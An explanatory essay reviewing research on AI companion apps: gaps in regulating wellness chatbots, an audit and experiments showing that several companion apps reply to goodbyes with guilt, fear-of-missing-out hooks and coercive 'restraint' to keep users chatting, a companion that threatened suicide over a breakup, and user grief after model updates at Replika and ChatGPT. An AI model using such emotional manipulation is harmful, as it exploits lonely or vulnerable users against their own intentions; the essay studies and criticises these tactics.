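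In *The health risks of generative AI-based wellness apps*, De Freitas and Cohen (2024) argue that this leaves chatbots in a regulatory "gray area," because people take mental-health problems to them regardless of how they are advertised. Their argument rests partly on evidence that users seek support during crises and sometimes get replies that put them at greater risk. De Freitas has said that the distinction between wellness products and medical devices dates from before AI, when a product could do little beyond what its maker advertised.

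He is right about that, but a rule written for wellness apps would not cover the many people who confide in ChatGPT. Enforcement may be another weakness. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* says that a company can even call its product therapy without regulatory consequence, although the exemption for healthy-lifestyle software does not cover treatment.

De Freitas and Cohen (2025), in *Unregulated emotional risks of AI wellness apps*, add two dangers of attachment that a regulator would miss by checking only how apps answer suicidal messages. Ambiguous loss is grief for someone who is neither fully present nor clearly gone, which a user may feel when an update changes a companion's personality. Dysfunctional dependence means continuing to use an app that is harming one's mental health.

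De Freitas wants regulators to make app providers explain how they prepare for rare but dangerous situations and for the risks of emotional attachment. Providers would also have to show that the benefits of any humanlike design outweigh its risks. Some existing law may already help, since the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive products and the European Union's AI Act covers manipulative techniques that exploit vulnerable people. When he described these proposals in 2025, he said that most of the problems were surfacing only in lawsuits, after the harm had occurred.

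Requiring companies to explain their plans would be easy, but a company could file an excellent plan and still rely on a filter for one word. Regulators would learn more by sending the app a thousand crisis messages and publishing the results, as De Freitas and his colleagues did. The rule on humanlike design would be harder to apply, because his own experiments suggest that warmth is what relieves loneliness. A company could justify a humanlike design by citing the 8.7-point drop in loneliness. To judge whether that benefit outweighs the risk of dependence, a regulator would need to know how users are doing weeks or months later, and companies have few favorable results of that kind to report so far.

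## Manipulative goodbyes and grief after updates

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a working paper partly funded by Harvard Business School, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Uğuralp measured how often companion apps discourage users from leaving when they say goodbye, and whether this works. They use the term "emotional manipulation" for emotionally loaded replies that discourage leaving, and they class it as a dark pattern, a design that steers users against their own intentions toward what benefits the company. The apps make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, all of which benefit from longer use.

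### What the apps replied

The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They searched conversations from three sources for 60 farewell expressions and found at least one in 23.2 percent of Cleverbot conversations, 11.5 percent of those on the wellness app Flourish, and 11.8 percent of the daily chats from the week-long loneliness experiment. Farewells were more common in longer conversations and appeared in more than half of some very long ones. This may mean that engaged users are more polite, but a longer conversation also has more chances to contain one of the 60 expressions.

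For the audit, the researchers chose six widely used apps and had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot, and then the researchers sent a goodbye from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now." They collected 200 replies per app. Two of them read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics:

- premature exit, which suggests that the user is leaving too soon (34.2 percent of manipulative replies)
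- emotional neglect, which implies that leaving will hurt the chatbot (21.1 percent)
- emotional pressure to respond, which presses the user with questions (19.8 percent)
- fear of missing out, which hints at some reward for staying (15.5 percent)
- physical or coercive restraint, which implies that the user cannot leave without the chatbot's permission (13.4 percent)
- ignoring the goodbye and carrying on (3.2 percent)

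The shares add up to more than 100 percent, apparently because some replies combined tactics.

PolyBuzz had the highest rate of manipulative replies, at 59 percent, followed by Talkie at 57, Replika at 31, Character.ai at 26.5 and Chai at 13.5. Flourish had none. The headline figure of 37.4 percent (374 of 1,000 replies) excludes Flourish. Including Flourish, the rate is 31.2 percent of 1,200 replies.

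The abstract nevertheless applies the 37 percent figure to "1,200 real farewells," and The Star's *Harvard researchers just documented how AI emotionally manipulates people* (2025) repeated the phrase. The apps and their replies were real, but no human user was trying to leave. Tangermann reported 43 percent in *Harvard Research Uncovers the Emotional Tactics Behind AI Chatbots*. That number probably comes from an earlier draft, because the paper's closing discussion still refers to "nearly half" of replies. Any average also hides large differences between apps, since PolyBuzz was more than four times as likely as Chai to send a manipulative reply.

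The audit does not show that the companies intended any of this. The researchers write that some platforms "actively exploit" farewells, but they leave open whether the behavior comes from developers' instructions or from the models' training, and whether designers know about it. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters chosen at random. Users create the characters on Character.ai, so a possessive boyfriend there may resist a goodbye because a user wrote him that way. Flourish shows that an app can do without these replies, but unlike the others it focuses on wellness, belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time. Still, a company can profit from behavior it did not design, and the companies in the audit have had good reason to check for this behavior since 2025.

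### Why people stayed

To test whether the replies work, the researchers ran an experiment in May 2025 with 1,161 online participants. Each chatted for 15 minutes with a version of Jessie, the chatbot from the loneliness experiments. A pop-up then told them to send one of three ready-made farewells. Jessie answered with either a friendly goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

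The most effective reply used the fear of missing out: "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." Participants who received it stayed for 98 seconds on average, compared with 16 seconds after the friendly goodbye, and sent 3.60 messages instead of 0.23. The other four replies also increased how long people stayed and how many messages and words they wrote. The 14-fold increase cited in the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) refers to the number of messages, and it is so large partly because people who got a friendly goodbye wrote almost nothing.

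Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint of "one more thing." Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five replies, but not the extra time, which suggests that annoyed participants typed a quick retort and left. One wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol." Guilt did not help explain any of the effects, perhaps because participants had chatted with Jessie for only 15 minutes.

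Enjoyment did not explain the effect either. If people had stayed because they were having fun, the reply would look more like good entertainment than manipulation. In a follow-up with 1,160 participants, those who received the fear-of-missing-out message expected to enjoy continuing about as much as those who received a neutral goodbye, with ratings near 57 out of 100 in both groups. Their curiosity was much higher, at about 68 compared with 51. More curious participants also tended to expect more enjoyment, so statistical analysis cannot cleanly separate the two, but on average the message raised curiosity without raising expected enjoyment.

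Politeness was also part of the reason people kept replying. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants had written back after a manipulative reply. About 43 percent responded politely, and 75 percent repeated that they were leaving, so much of the additional engagement consisted of people trying to leave a second time. Some were polite even after the chatbot had pretended to grab them by the arm, and one participant offered to come back after eight that evening.

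The follow-up also compared people who had talked to Jessie for five minutes with people who had talked for 15. The message worked equally well on both groups, so it does not depend on much rapport. But a 15-minute chat is very different from a relationship of several months. Participants also said goodbye because a pop-up told them to, and people who have not decided to leave may be easier to keep. On the other hand, paid participants may be in more of a hurry than people at home in the evening.

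*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Hiniker, 2026) used diaries and interviews to study 16 young adults with romantic AI partners. Their companions coaxed them to continue conversations and claimed to need their care, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The study is too small to measure how common such behavior is or how much longer it keeps people talking, but it shows that tactics like those in the audit also occur in established relationships, where guilt has had time to develop.

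### The cost to companies

After the first experiment, a participant posted a screenshot of Jessie's reply on Reddit, and others compared the chatbot to controlling former partners. This led De Freitas and his co-authors to ask whether such replies are bad for business. They showed 1,137 people a short exchange on a fictional company's app, ending in a neutral goodbye or one of the five manipulative replies. Participants then rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines those ratings with the results of the first experiment.

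| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterward | Messages sent afterward | Intent to stop using the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | 16 | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Coercive restraint | 63 | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Premature exit | 43 | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 | 0.93 | 70.0 |

Coercive and needy replies also made people more inclined to warn others about the app and to think the company deserved to be sued. The fear-of-missing-out message, which kept people longest, did not measurably worsen their answers to any of these questions.

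The researchers warn that such messages may prolong use "without detection." But participants rated the message as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, which suggests that they noticed it, and they did not hold it against the company. Customers who react this way will not force companies to stop, though people might be less forgiving if they got the same hint every night and it never led to anything.

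De Freitas and his co-authors argue that the tactics fit the Federal Trade Commission's description of dark patterns as designs that impair consumers' autonomy. They also compare the tactics to the "subliminal" techniques covered by the EU's AI Act, but this comparison is less convincing because the user can read the message on the screen. The study has drawn attention in technology policy. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, interviewed De Freitas and Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, about dark patterns in companions.

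### Updates that users mourn

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content on the app. Replika's maker, Luka, responded by removing erotic role-play for users worldwide. Companions that used to flirt with subscribers now replied "let's change the subject." Some users said they were heartbroken, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide hotlines.

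In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) used the episode to study identity discontinuity, a user's sense that a chatbot has become someone else after an update. They expected a companion that suddenly turned cold to seem like a different one, just as patients whose moral character changes seem like different people.

They began by measuring how close users felt to Replika. In a survey of 101 people from Replika forums, users felt closer to the chatbot than to a close friend, and only a close family member scored higher. Another 120 users, whom Replika's chief executive helped to recruit, imagined losing various things forever. They expected to mourn Replika (64.0 out of 100) more than a favorite brand (46.6) but less than a pet (74.8). They expected to be about equally disappointed at losing Replika and a favorite app, so their mourning scores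 seem to reflect more than annoyance at losing a good product. But both groups came from online fan communities, whose members are probably unusually fond of the chatbot.

The researchers then analyzed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141 after the update, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. They found no comparable shift toward negative posts in the same season of 2022 or around a later Replika update. Posts containing mental-health terms increased from 4 to 63, or from 0.13 to 0.65 percent of all posts. Posts mentioning a refund rose from 3 to 321, so part of the outcry came from customers who had lost something they paid for.

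*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes rules for AI systems that form bonds with people and treats the Replika case as its strongest evidence. It cites the fivefold rise in mental-health posts as part of the first causal evidence that updates can harm users. But De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that the Reddit data cannot establish causation. Their causal evidence comes from experiments in which people only imagined an update.

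In one study, 320 users of companion apps imagined that an update had either changed nothing or made their companion cold. Their expected mourning averaged 8.5 out of 100 if nothing had changed and 50.6 if the companion had turned cold. If the company let users go back to the old version, expected mourning after the cold update fell to 39.0.

In another experiment, which borrowed from the film *Her*, some participants imagined a more capable companion that talked to more than 8,000 other users and was deeply in love with over 600 of them. They agreed that it was technically better, but their mourning averaged 40.0, compared with 13.9 for an unchanged companion. An update that only improved the companion's language skills still raised mourning to 21.4, so developers cannot assume that users will welcome a better model.

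### From Replika to ChatGPT

De Freitas extended this research in a 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. As Boles reports, he and his colleagues analyzed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after Replika's February 2023 update and OpenAI's move to GPT-5 in August 2025. The move to GPT-5 reportedly made ChatGPT colder and less likely to flatter users. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 percent on the Replika forums and from 20 to 33 percent on the ChatGPT forums. Users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else," which resembles the ambiguous loss that De Freitas and Cohen had warned about.

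The ChatGPT result shows that people can feel this kind of loss over a product sold as a general assistant. Among posts that expressed an attachment-related loss, about 20 percent on Replika's forums and 15 percent on ChatGPT's also mentioned mental health, with words like "depressed" or "can't cope." These percentages don't measure how many users were grieving.

The reaction was stronger on the Replika forums. This may be because the app was built for intimacy, or because Replika removed a sexual feature without warning, whereas OpenAI announced its update in advance. Two cases are too few to tell which difference mattered. De Freitas acknowledges that his team measured language rather than clinical symptoms and that Reddit users are not typical. He suspects that the reactions reflect both the users' circumstances, such as having fewer offline friends, and the design of the apps. Some of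 the negativity may also have come from people who rarely posted while they were content, since the number of posts per day quadrupled in the earlier Replika data.

Another researcher found similar grief in 1,482 posts from #Keep4o, a protest by users who wanted GPT-4o back, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*. Protesters are a poor sample of ChatGPT users, but their posts show that some people experienced the change as a bereavement.

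### Is attachment itself a problem?

"Attachment to an AI is not problematic per se," De Freitas told Boles, adding that it can provide security and support that make a person more resilient. He thinks the danger is that attached users become vulnerable to whatever the company does. This view fits his finding that companions can relieve loneliness, at least briefly, and it places responsibility on companies rather than their customers.

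Some psychologists question whether the word "attachment" is justified. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies that found meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots but no proof of true psychological attachment or of a distinct behavioral addiction. De Freitas's survey and Reddit data would not settle the question, because feeling close to something and expecting to mourn it are only parts of what psychologists mean by attachment. His practical warning still holds, because an update can hurt people whether or not their bond counts as attachment.

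A more serious challenge comes from *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, in which three relationship researchers argue that chatbots make only superficial requests of their users, so people miss the benefits of negotiating with a partner and making sacrifices for one. If this is right, deep attachment could harm users even if the company behaved perfectly. Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI’s new normal* describes a woman who considers herself married to a ChatGPT-powered companion. The time she spends with it would be a problem even if OpenAI never changed its model again, and she is working with a therapist to cut it from 15 hours a day to eight.

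De Freitas and his co-authors advise companies to avoid updates that disrupt a companion's identity and, failing that, to let users return to an earlier version. Luka allowed this in March 2023 for people who had joined before February, and OpenAI made GPT-4o available again after the protests. But an old version comforts users only while the company keeps it running, and Semafor later found users mourning GPT-4o even though OpenAI had tried to build its "warmth" into newer models. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) consider how a relationship with a companion might end well, and point to the Tamagotchi, a digital pet of the 1990s. Some Tamagotchis died of neglect, which upset their young owners, but others grew up, found a partner and moved out.

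Sometimes a company ought to change a companion. Italy's regulator wanted to protect minors, and a less flattering ChatGPT may be better for many of its users. Removing manipulative goodbyes could also cause grief. A user whose companion has always begged her to stay might take a plain "goodbye" as a sign that it no longer cares, and the experiment with the cold companion suggests that she would grieve. Companies should still remove the begging, but they should tell users why beforehand. Users reacted more mildly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had announced in advance, but that is at most weak evidence that a warning helps.
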